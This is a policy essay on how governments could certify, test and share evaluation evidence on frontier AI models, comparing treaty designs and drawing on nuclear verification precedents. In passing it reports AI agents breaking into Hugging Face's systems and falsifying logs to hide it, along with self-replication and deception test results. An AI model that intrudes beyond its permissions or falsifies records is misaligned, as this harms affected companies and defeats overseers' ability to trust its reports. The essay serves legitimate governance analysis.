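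Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, had proposed a similar bargain, under which countries without a certified system of AI regulation could not import advanced chips. He points out that each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts trade in nuclear technology, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He would also have regulators use independent tests to decide on releases, and would eventually send inspectors to data centres. He expects his institutions to take years or decades to set up. Trager's body could start sooner, largely because it would not have inspectors.

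The main objection is that a country could pass because it had the required laws, while its regulator missed dangerous models. The FATF rates laws and results separately, and its ratings show how common the gap between them is. Data from cloud companies could expose an unreported training run, but not poor work by an evaluator. The certifying body would probably have to rerun a sample of each country's evaluations, which would bring back some of the intrusion that Trager wants to avoid. It would also have to work much faster than the FATF.

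In the hypothetical case, the body would check whether American law required a test and whether a regulator could act on the score of 60, but would not test the Californian model itself. Federal law requires no test, though the government has used export controls to hold models back, so the United States would probably fail certification. Members would then have to restrict trade with the country that supplies much of their AI, and many would hesitate. Even if Congress passed the necessary law, a regulator would have to decide whether 60 out of 100 amounts to a threat to critical infrastructure. Two certified countries could decide differently unless the standards specified a test.

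### Treaties that a test result triggers

The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) explains the logic of a threshold agreement, under which a developer whose model has capability X must delay its work until safeguards Y are in place. People who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can sign the same commitment, because those who expect no danger don't expect to have to act on it. Such agreements were easier to reach in 2024, when the most powerful models were not yet capable enough to trigger them. A treaty on hacking signed today might immediately apply to several existing models.

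Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, had turned the idea into a procedure for developers a year earlier:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Each time a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
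5. Developers resume only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The third step matters most for cooperation because, without it, a company that found and reported a danger would fall behind rivals that had not looked. A treaty could make governments enforce the same steps. A milder treaty would only require governments to consult each other when a model crossed the threshold, which is roughly what the institution proposed in the Call for Control would do.

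Threshold treaties need more precise tests than the other designs, because a few points can decide whether a company stops work. If testers draw 100 systems at random, a model that would succeed on 45% of all such systems has about an 18% chance of reaching a 50% threshold. A model with a true rate of 55% has about a 13% chance of falling short. Using the majority result of three independent tests would reduce those risks to about 9% and 5%. Governments would also have to agree on the threshold. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) notes that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set capability thresholds, but without a common benchmark.

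Some supporters of a treaty avoid this problem by limiting computing power instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty that would cap the size of training runs. Officials can count computing power before a model exists, but they can measure its abilities only afterwards. However, better methods let developers get more from the same computers, so a fixed cap would gradually stop corresponding to any particular level of danger. The proposal acknowledges drawbacks, including the loss of the American lead in AI, possible leaks of sensitive information during verification, and losses for industry and financial markets.

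Most critics doubt that rivals would keep their word. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze when it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it, and whether Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that a slowdown is workable even though monitoring one is technically difficult. A duty to consult needs much less trust than a duty to pause, because a country gives up almost nothing by attending a meeting.

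A treaty that penalises high scores rewards weak testing. If a developer expects a score of 60 to block its sales, it has a reason to hire testers who will find only 45. The testers should therefore be independent, and the treaty should set minimum standards for elicitation as well as a limit on the score.

If a treaty covering the Californian model set a limit of 50 and repeat tests confirmed the result of 60, the developer would have to stop the release, and its rivals would pause similar work until they all had adequate safeguards. If the treaty required only consultation, ministers would meet, but the company would go ahead with the release unless the American government intervened.

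### Tests as the price of entry to a market

In a commentary summarised by PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose starting without either superpower. They want countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members to admit AI models to their combined markets only after pre-deployment testing and independent audits. The coalition would share testing facilities, jointly fund safety institutes and run a common incident-reporting system. LaForge and Orr hope it will bring a joint programme to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

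Countries have more influence over a developer when they pool their markets. Suppose stronger safeguards would cost a company $300 million a year, and it earns $100 million a year in profit in each of ten countries. If only one country demands the safeguards, the company does better to leave, but if all ten do, leaving would lose it $1 billion a year, so it does better to comply. The members' power comes from their customers, since they have little computing capacity. The Korea Times puts the American share of AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at 5%.

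The coalition would need test and audit reports that every member accepts, from shared laboratories or approved auditors. A model that failed would stay off the members' markets until it passed. But the likely members are far from having a common rule. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that they address similar subjects in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Of the 17 jurisdictions that define which models their rules cover, 15 use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. The other two, the EU and South Korea, use a property of the model itself together with a numerical threshold.

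Dependence on American technology is a bigger problem. The Asia Research Institute's *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?* argues that middle powers must now build safety frameworks, but must also work closely with the Silicon Valley companies that dominate their technology. A government whose hospitals and ministries run on American models would find it painful to exclude the next one. The United States might also retaliate, as it did with tariffs over the European ban on hormone-treated beef.

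The reply is that dependence is already risky, as customers learned when Washington suspended models in mid-2026. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* warns that each unpredictable American pause pushes buyers towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as good. A coalition with published tests would at least give its members a rule they had helped to write, and it could apply the same tests to Chinese models. Its threat would be most credible if the EU joined, because the AI Office can already take a model off a large market. Without the EU, waiting would probably do developers little harm.

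The Californian company could not sell its model in the coalition until its safeguards proved effective. It might then strengthen them everywhere, because maintaining one version is cheaper, or it might sell a version with weaker safeguards elsewhere. If it did the latter, a criminal outside the coalition could buy the model and use it to attack a hospital inside, while the hospital's own security staff could not use it to look for vulnerabilities. The coalition would do better to let vetted defenders use such a model early and keep the ban for everyone else.

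### Amodei's ladder

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers should slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work can keep up. He proposed three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

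The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the possible agreements in the third step from easiest to hardest to reach. The easiest is a ban on AI help with biological weapons, followed by pre-release tests of powerful models for hacking, biological and alignment risks. Next is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. The hardest is a full pause, which Amodei considers unlikely because countries could hardly verify it.

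Each rung needs different evidence. For the ban on help with biological weapons, testers would have to attack a model's safeguards and report how long the safeguards held. Testing before release needs capability and safeguard results on all three risks, which embedded evaluators and other outside testers could produce. For the speed limit, somebody would have to measure how fast AI is improving itself. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that no instrument can do this. Amodei's model for the speed limit is the Soviet-American arms talks of the 1970s. Those talks capped missiles, which satellites can count, but outside observers can't tell whether the AI in a data centre is training its successor or answering ordinary questions.

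The consequences of failure are clearest in Anthropic's proposals for domestic law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block or deter the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. In June 2026 Amodei compared this to how the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined legislation that includes risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators and speed limits. An international agreement on the second rung would presumably oblige each government to pass similar laws.

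The ladder needs the cooperation of the United States and China, and both governments reacted badly. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that a Chinese spokesman warned against "fearmongering", and that President Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a conspiracy that could let China overtake the United States. Beijing had an obvious grievance, since Amodei wants China to accept limits while the United States keeps advanced chips from it and widens its lead. He replies that a bigger lead over the next three to five years would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later.

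This reply is not very persuasive for the upper rungs, since a country that is behind has little reason to accept a speed limit that preserves the gap. This problem matters less for the lower rungs because, whichever country is ahead, China and the United States both gain if terrorists cannot get a model's help with a biological weapon.

If both countries had agreed to the second rung, evaluators would discover before launch that the Californian model scored 60, and perhaps during training if they worked inside the company. The American government would hold the model back until its safeguards passed a further test. China would have to do the same with a Chinese model, but each country would need some way to know that the other had complied. The bottom rung would not apply, because the danger is not biological. The speed limit would apply only if the company were also using the model to build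 its successor.

### The designs compared

| Design | Evidence it needs | Who produces it | After a bad result | The model that scores 60 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certification of countries | National laws, and signs that regulators enforce them | The body's reviewers, using data from cloud companies and developers | Members restrict AI trade with the country | Its fate depends on the American regulator, which the body reviews |
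| Threshold treaty | Scores on a common test with an agreed limit | Independent evaluators, preferably several | A duty to pause or to consult | The developer and its rivals pause, or ministers meet |
| Market-access coalition | Test and audit reports that all members accept | Shared laboratories or approved auditors | No sale in the members' markets | Sale elsewhere only, until its safeguards pass |
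| Amodei's ladder | Test results on the lower rungs; a measure of self-improvement higher up | Embedded and other outside evaluators | The home government blocks release | Washington holds it back until its safeguards pass |

Governments could combine several of these proposals. A certification body could require its members to test before release, and a coalition could use the treaty's threshold as its condition of entry. All the proposals would benefit from the common framework promised in Paris, because each eventually needs a test result that several governments trust.

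### Sovereignty

The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* opposes any international effort to pace AI. The article argues that China would sign the agreement and then ignore it, that nobody could inspect Chinese developers, and that the committee would therefore slow only the United States. It also suggests that the agreement's supporters would appoint themselves to the committee.

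The argument is strongest against a treaty that requires a pause, because one side could gain a decisive advantage by cheating. Governments give up much less under certification, since their own legislatures pass the rules and their own regulators apply them. But calling certification voluntary would be misleading if countries that declined it lost their supply of chips. The argument is weakest against the market-access coalition, because deciding what may be sold at home is an ordinary use of sovereignty, and American companies could always sell elsewhere.

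Smaller countries have the opposite complaint, that others will write their rules. Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* observes that countries outside the 46-member Global Partnership on AI can join only if they endorse OECD principles they may have had no part in drafting. A certification body founded by a few rich countries would repeat the problem and add trade penalties. Tech Policy Press' *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* makes a related point about the United States, where the heads of three AI companies published most of a proposed regime in the summer of 2026 without a treaty, charter or vote.

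### Incumbents' advantage

In *Why the U.S. and China can't hit the brakes on AI*, Lee, a former president of the South Korean university KAIST, suspects mixed motives behind calls for restraint, because barriers raised before latecomers catch up favour the companies already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The New Indian Express reports that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI made the same argument when they telephoned the president in August and stopped a plan for an industry regulator, which they said would entrench the top three developers.

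This objection is weak when it concerns the cost of testing. A set of evaluations might cost a few million dollars, far less than a frontier training run, and governments could run the tests free for smaller companies. The effect on companies' competitive positions is more serious. If every developer pauses when the leader's model crosses a threshold, companies that have not reached it remain behind. An agreement that applied only to models over the threshold would instead delay the leader first and let the others catch up.

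Any rule that depends on keeping safeguards in place also favours companies that run models on their own computers. A developer that publishes a model for download cannot stop users from removing the safeguards, so it may be unable to comply above the threshold. That would hurt many Chinese companies as well as Mistral, and benefit Anthropic and OpenAI. The rule may still be right, because a dangerous model is more dangerous when anyone can modify it, but its supporters should admit which companies it benefits.

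The companies may still be sincere. The New Indian Express points out that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which suggests that AI companies have not captured the US government. Governments can reduce the risk of capture by choosing the tests and thresholds themselves and applying them to models already on sale.

### False assurance

An agreement could also make people feel safer than they are. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf, in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, and that no such power backs the evaluators. The New Indian Express adds that supervisors employ bank examiners, whereas an AI company invites its evaluators, signs their contracts and keeps a narrow power to redact what they publish. Amodei has asked governments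 to make embedded evaluators compulsory, which would address part of this criticism, but a public body would also have to appoint and pay them.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks even Anthropic's practices are far too weak for the systems it is trying to build, so an agreement that brought every company up to that level would certify an unsafe industry. Current tests cannot settle whether he is right, because that depends on how dangerous future models turn out to be. But his argument is a good reason to write thresholds that governments can tighten, and to avoid calling a model "safe" because it passed.

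Combining the designs could make the problem worse. If a certification body, a coalition and two national regulators all approve the Californian model's successor, the public will see four approvals, but all four may rest on one evaluator's report, as foreign approvals of the 737 MAX rested on Boeing's. Each approval should therefore list the tests behind it, the version tested and its own expiry date, and at least one of the four bodies should run its own test before approving the model.

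## Sharing evaluation evidence between rival states

The United States and China produce most of the world's frontier models, so almost any agreement on those models would require each government to act on test results from a rival. Even the Network's members, most of them allies, needed weeks to find out why their scores differed. Rivals also have reasons to hide their own results and distrust each other's.

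### Why rivals withhold results or doubt them

A rival can learn from a test result how capable a model is. If an American institute reported that a new model could break into 60 of 100 test systems, Chinese officials would learn what kind of attack to expect and roughly how far behind their own developers were. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes President Trump on this point in September 2026: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." A country that is behind may also want secrecy, since low scores would suggest that export controls on chips are working.

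Evaluation materials can help people misuse AI or cause the harms being tested for. Questions about why a culture of dangerous bacteria died, with the correct answers, would help someone who was struggling to keep one alive. A hacking test built on an undisclosed software flaw reveals that flaw to anyone who sees the test, and a record of which attacks got past a model's safeguards shows future attackers which methods to try.

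Giving a rival access to a model also carries a commercial risk. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* reports that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, or training a model on another model's output. China called the accusation groundless. Testing and distillation both involve sending a model thousands of prompts and storing the answers, so a developer could easily mistake one for the other.

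The government that receives a result may doubt that the tested model is the one in use. The developer could have submitted a weaker version, or one with extra safeguards. Suppose country B thinks there is a 30% chance that country A's new model is dangerous, and A reports that the model passed its tests. A safe model always passes. If A's testers are honest and miss only 20% of dangerous models, B should lower its estimate to

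(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 8%

If B believes that A would pass 80% of dangerous models, through carelessness or deceit, the same report lowers B's estimate only to about 26%, so B learns almost nothing from it. B has much less reason to doubt A when A admits that its model failed, because the admission embarrasses A. Rivals may therefore learn more from each other's incident reports than from assurances.

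### What rivals can share at least risk

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, assess four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. They judge that two areas carry less risk than the others: research on ways to verify claims about AI systems, and writing common protocols, because the participants mostly record what they all already know. They consider shared infrastructure and joint evaluations harder, but do not advise against them.

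Their reasoning suggests an order for the kinds of evidence that governments might exchange, from least to most sensitive.

| Evidence | What a rival could gain | A safer form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Terminology | Almost nothing | Open publication |
| Methods | Skill at testing and elicitation | General procedures without the best prompts |
| Incident reports | Knowledge of weak points in companies' systems | What happened and who is at risk, with details after repairs |
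| Summary results | An estimate of who is ahead, and by how much | Broad bands instead of exact scores |
| Test items | Material for misuse, and answers to train on | Harmless sample items |
| Model access | Outputs to copy, or the model itself if security fails | Supervised tests on the developer's computers |

The order has exceptions. A report of an AI attack on a military network would be more sensitive than most summary scores, and an elicitation method that doubles a model's success at hacking is close to being a weapon.

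Bucknall and colleagues describe the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent for reporting evaluation results in broad bands. The treaty let members fly over one another's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Two governments could similarly agree to report only whether a model's hacking score was below 30, from 30 to 59, or 60 and above. Each could then tell whether the other's model had reached a threshold set at 30 or 60 without learning its exact score.

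Rival states can share some evaluation tools without an agreement. For example, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, runs some of its tests on Inspect, free evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute. Bucknall and colleagues think general tools like this probably don't reveal national secrets.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

US-China talks on AI guardrails began at a summit in Beijing in May. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected a protocol on best practices for keeping the most powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors. A few days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026).

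Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the US-China AI dialogue as part of their trade talks. They held the first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue before the end*. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit that month, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and another round of talks by November. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese statement, and Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) gives the American one.

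Testing became part of US-China plans on 10 November, when Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later.

| Subject | Before Shenzhen | After Shenzhen, up to early December |
| --- | --- | --- |
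| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices | No public report that it took place |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September, not yet working in mid-November | No public report that it works |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump reluctant in September | Trump said he and Xi had agreed to create some |
| Military decisions | No announcement | Bessent said both leaders wanted humans always involved |

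The Shenzhen talks therefore produced statements about AI, but so far no shared evidence. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Bessent described the military understanding on television, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that it appeared in no written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Xi's published remarks were more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), he calls for closer coordination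 against AI safety risks and says AI must stay under human control. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

The incident channel would be useful even without an exchange of test methods, but it needs reporting rules as well as a direct line between officials. Until mid-November, senior officials relied largely on contacting one another directly, according to VOA (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. American federal law does not yet require such reports. Triolo suggests an AI agent's unauthorised entry into another country's systems as a likely trigger, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic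 harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face would have met Triolo's threshold if the company had been Chinese, but perhaps not Chan's.

VOA also reports that those agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If a government sends a rival an incident report based on one company's logs, it may unknowingly pass on false evidence, so the report should list which records investigators checked against an independent copy.

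### Chinese and Western tests of the same models

Chinese groups already publish the kind of results such an exchange might cover. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested 18 models in seven risk areas. Thirteen were free to download, and the other five were American products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The laboratory had developed its thresholds with Concordia AI. A "yellow line" is an early warning that calls for stronger safeguards, and a "red line" means the developer should suspend development or release.

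No model crossed a red line, and none reached the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reached the yellow line for deception or self-replication. Most models reached it for persuasion. The laboratory could not rule out that most had also reached it for biological and chemical risks.

Western tests of some of the same models reached similar conclusions. In April 2025 OpenAI placed o4-mini below its "high" threshold for biology, hacking and self-improvement, but warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In its RepliBench tests, the British institute found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do many of the steps needed to copy itself to other computers, but that models did not yet pose a credible threat of doing so. The American centre's 2025 evaluation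 of DeepSeek also covered DeepSeek-R1-0528, one of the models tested in Shanghai, but its security tests focused on how easily attackers could hijack or jailbreak the model, so the two sets of findings are hard to compare.

The sharpest disagreement was between two Chinese groups. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University reported that Llama-3.1-70B had copied itself in 50% of trials and Qwen-2.5-72B in 90%, and concluded that both had crossed a red line. Shanghai AI Laboratory tested the same two models and concluded that neither had crossed the red line it had set. Different definitions probably explain much of the disagreement. The Fudan researchers counted any separate running copy, while the laboratory's definition requires an agent to set up a complete copy on other machines without supervision.

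Scores differ as well. The Shanghai report gives DeepSeek-R1-0528 a score of 69.7% on the 198 science questions of GPQA-Diamond, while DeepSeek reported 81.0%. The normalised difference is about 1.3 even without allowing for the shared questions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Broad verdicts on danger can hold despite a gap this large when every model is far from the threshold, but not when a model is near it.

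These results describe the models of mid-2025, and AI agents have since broken into real companies' systems. Shanghai AI Laboratory's February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), has harder hacking scenarios and examines agents whose behaviour worsens as they add to their own memory and tools, but its five risk areas no longer include biology and chemistry. The same month, a Beijing institute published a separate set of frontier-risk tests, *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Concordia AI also wrote a risk framework for downloadable models with Z.ai, the Chinese company that developed GLM-5.2 (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

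### Testing a model without permission

When a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. Testers need no account, the developer cannot see or block their prompts, and nobody can swap the model partway through. Testers can also remove the safeguards by further training to see what the model can do without them. An institute in another country can then repeat the tests on an identical file, which answers most of the doubts of a government that distrusts the first institute.

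The main practical barrier is hardware. DeepSeek-R1-0528 has 685 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 685 gigabytes, but eight chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each hold only 640. A poor country's institute would struggle to run the model at all, let alone make the thousands of attempts in a large hacking test.

Closed models are harder for outsiders to test than models with published weights. An outside tester sends prompts over the internet to whatever version the company chooses to run, with its filters switched on, and the company can close the account. China's leading developers publish many of their best models, while the leading American developers mostly keep theirs closed. American institutes can therefore study Chinese models far more thoroughly than Chinese institutes can study American ones. Washington has little reason to give up this advantage, and Beijing has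 reason to ask for something in return in talks about testing. Chinese officials could also reduce the imbalance by telling their companies to stop publishing weights, which would leave both countries with less evidence.

A test of the model file alone leaves out the filters and instructions that companies add to their chatbots, so it is better evidence of what a criminal could do with the model than of how safe the chatbot is.

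### Proving which model was tested

For closed models, a government would like proof that the version its rival tested is the version that customers use. The rival would like to provide this proof without handing over the weights. Cryptographers have a partial solution in the hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can work back from the code to the weights. A scheme could work like this:

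1. The developer calculates the hash of its finished model and gives it to both governments.
2. Testers load the model into a secure area of a chip, which calculates the hash again and signs the test results together with it.
3. Inspectors later pick computers at random from those serving customers and ask each for a signed hash of the model it is running.
4. If a hash does not match, the developer has to explain the difference.

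Random checks can be quite efficient. If a developer secretly ran a different model on 10% of its computers, checking 30 at random would find at least one of them about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). But every legitimate update also changes the hash, so the developer would have to register each one. The scheme would also need to cover the filters and instructions around the model, since changing those could make the same weights much safer or more dangerous.

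The mathematics of hashing is mature, but secure chips are less mature. In October 2025 American researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could forge the signatures of leading secure chips with equipment costing less than $1,000. A state or company under inspection has that access. Chinese officials would also have to trust a signature from an American chip.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the need to trust a chip. They let a developer prove mathematically that an answer came from the model with the registered hash, without revealing anything else about the weights. But the proofs are slow to generate. In 2024 a team at the University of Waterloo needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, and an agent may need many thousands of passes to complete a task. Inspectors could ask for proofs of a few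 randomly chosen answers, but probably not of a whole hacking test.

In 2025, Bucknall and colleagues wrote that methods for verifying the use of AI hardware were at an early stage. They warned that a rival who helped write the verification software might hide a back door in it. They proposed developing the software in public and paying large rewards to people who find flaws. Neither side gives up an advantage by doing this, so it is a good candidate for early joint work.

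### The seismic trials

Seismologists began sharing evidence across the Cold War divide long before their governments agreed to ban nuclear tests. In 1976 a disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could detect underground explosions together. Its members came from both blocs and neutral countries, and they ran three large trials.

In a 1984 trial, 37 countries exchanged basic seismic measurements, such as a wave's arrival time and strength at each station. In a second trial in 1991, they exchanged full recordings and compared results from four data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. The third trial began in January 1995 with a single prototype data centre, only a year after formal negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty had started. The UN adopted the treaty in September 1996. The negotiators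 could rely on a monitoring system that had already worked on a smaller scale.

A related experiment, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, settled a dispute over how to interpret seismic measurements of Soviet nuclear tests. The United States had accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding an agreed limit of 150 kilotons. But explosions at the main Soviet test site, in present-day Kazakhstan, produced stronger signals than explosions of the same size in Nevada because the rock was different. A common estimate of the difference was 0.35 units of magnitude. If magnitude rises by about 0.75 for every tenfold increase in explosion size, an analyst who ignored the rock would overestimate the size of a Soviet explosion by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.75), or almost three. In the experiment, each country measured an explosion at the other's test site, which gave both a direct check on their formulas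 for calculating size from magnitude.

AI testers could follow the same sequence. American and Chinese institutes might first exchange summary scores on a harmless test of one downloadable model, then full logs, and only later results on closed models. As in the Network's pilot, they could trace differences in their scores to settings before any government had to act on a score. They could start now, since both already have the models and some of the same software.

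Monitoring stations for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can detect a nuclear explosion from abroad because its shock waves cross borders whether or not the government wants them to. Data centres emit no comparable signal. Good evidence also did not secure full acceptance of the treaty. The stations detected all six of North Korea's declared tests between 2006 and 2017, but the United States and China have never ratified the treaty, and it is still not in force.

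### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna, has to send inspectors into buildings to check the nuclear material that countries declare. The inspectors count containers, weigh and sample the contents, attach seals and install cameras. They then compare the amount they find with the amount the records imply. If a plant started the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, received 200 and sent out 180, it should have 520. If inspectors find 517, three kilograms are unaccounted for.

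Measurement error limits what a plant's plutonium accounts can prove. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, but at a plant that handles 8,000 kilograms a year, an error of 1% is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth. A calculated shortfall of 3 kilograms therefore doesn't rule out the loss of enough material for a bomb, so inspectors also use seals and cameras to check whether anyone has moved the material.

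Counting declared material also fails if a country hides some. Before 1991, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites but did not discover its secret weapons programme. A protocol agreed in 1997 lets the IAEA visit more places and collect dust samples, which can reveal undeclared work. The agency removes the country's name from these samples before sending them to laboratories in several countries, so the analysts cannot favour or punish any country.

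Model weights have no such balance, because someone can copy them and leave the original in place. Chips are easier to count, and inspectors could compare a register of declared models with what the chips are running. An AI body could adopt the blind samples more easily. It could send transcripts of a model's answers to graders in several countries without saying which country's model wrote them, though graders would sometimes guess the country from the style.

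Nuclear safeguards are not a precedent for equal inspection between rivals. Countries without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, but the United States and China, the two countries whose AI developers matter most, open only the civilian sites they choose to offer.

### Whether agreement is possible at all

Chatham House, a British think tank, considers enforceable agreements politically untenable for now. In its view, the United States has no incentive to limit its companies through a treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept provisions that give outsiders access to confidential weights and training processes. Governments also increasingly disagree about what counts as credible evidence.

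Chinese companies release the weights of many of their best models, which weakens the point about weights. But they keep their training data and methods secret, and inspectors would need those to learn how a model acquired an ability. China's current rules would not help them. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that no independent evaluator has a right to stay inside a laboratory during training. American federal law gives evaluators no such right either.

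Even perfect access to declared models would miss a secret one. This is a serious problem for a treaty that caps what countries may build, because one hidden model could break it. It matters much less for an exchange of evidence about products on sale. If a Chinese hospital uses an American model, a reliable test of that model is useful to the hospital even if the Pentagon has secret models.

Past agreements between the United States and China are a better reason for doubt. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel draws on his experience as an American diplomat. China suspended several dialogues after the Speaker of the House visited Taiwan in 2022. In 2015 the two countries promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, but the promise depended on judging each other's intent, and it did not last. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted by VOA, thinks September's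 modest results may be close to the most the relationship can support.

Kimmel nevertheless recommends starting with one or two of the easiest subjects. A common definition of an AI incident or an exchange of test methods would qualify, since neither requires one government to trust another's claims about a model. Rival states have some experience of sharing technology that makes both safer. Bucknall and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

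Chatham House expects serious cooperation only after a crisis, and it may well be right. But officials would need to agree on test methods, incident thresholds and contact points beforehand, because they could not do so during the crisis itself. The seismologists had 18 years to prepare before formal negotiations began, and those preparing for AI negotiations are unlikely to have as long. An unused channel may also fail when it is needed. Kimmel recalls that the Chinese side did not answer when an American defence secretary called on the military hotline during the 2023 spy balloon incident. The two governments should use the new AI channel for minor incidents first, so that the technical staff on each side know who will answer.
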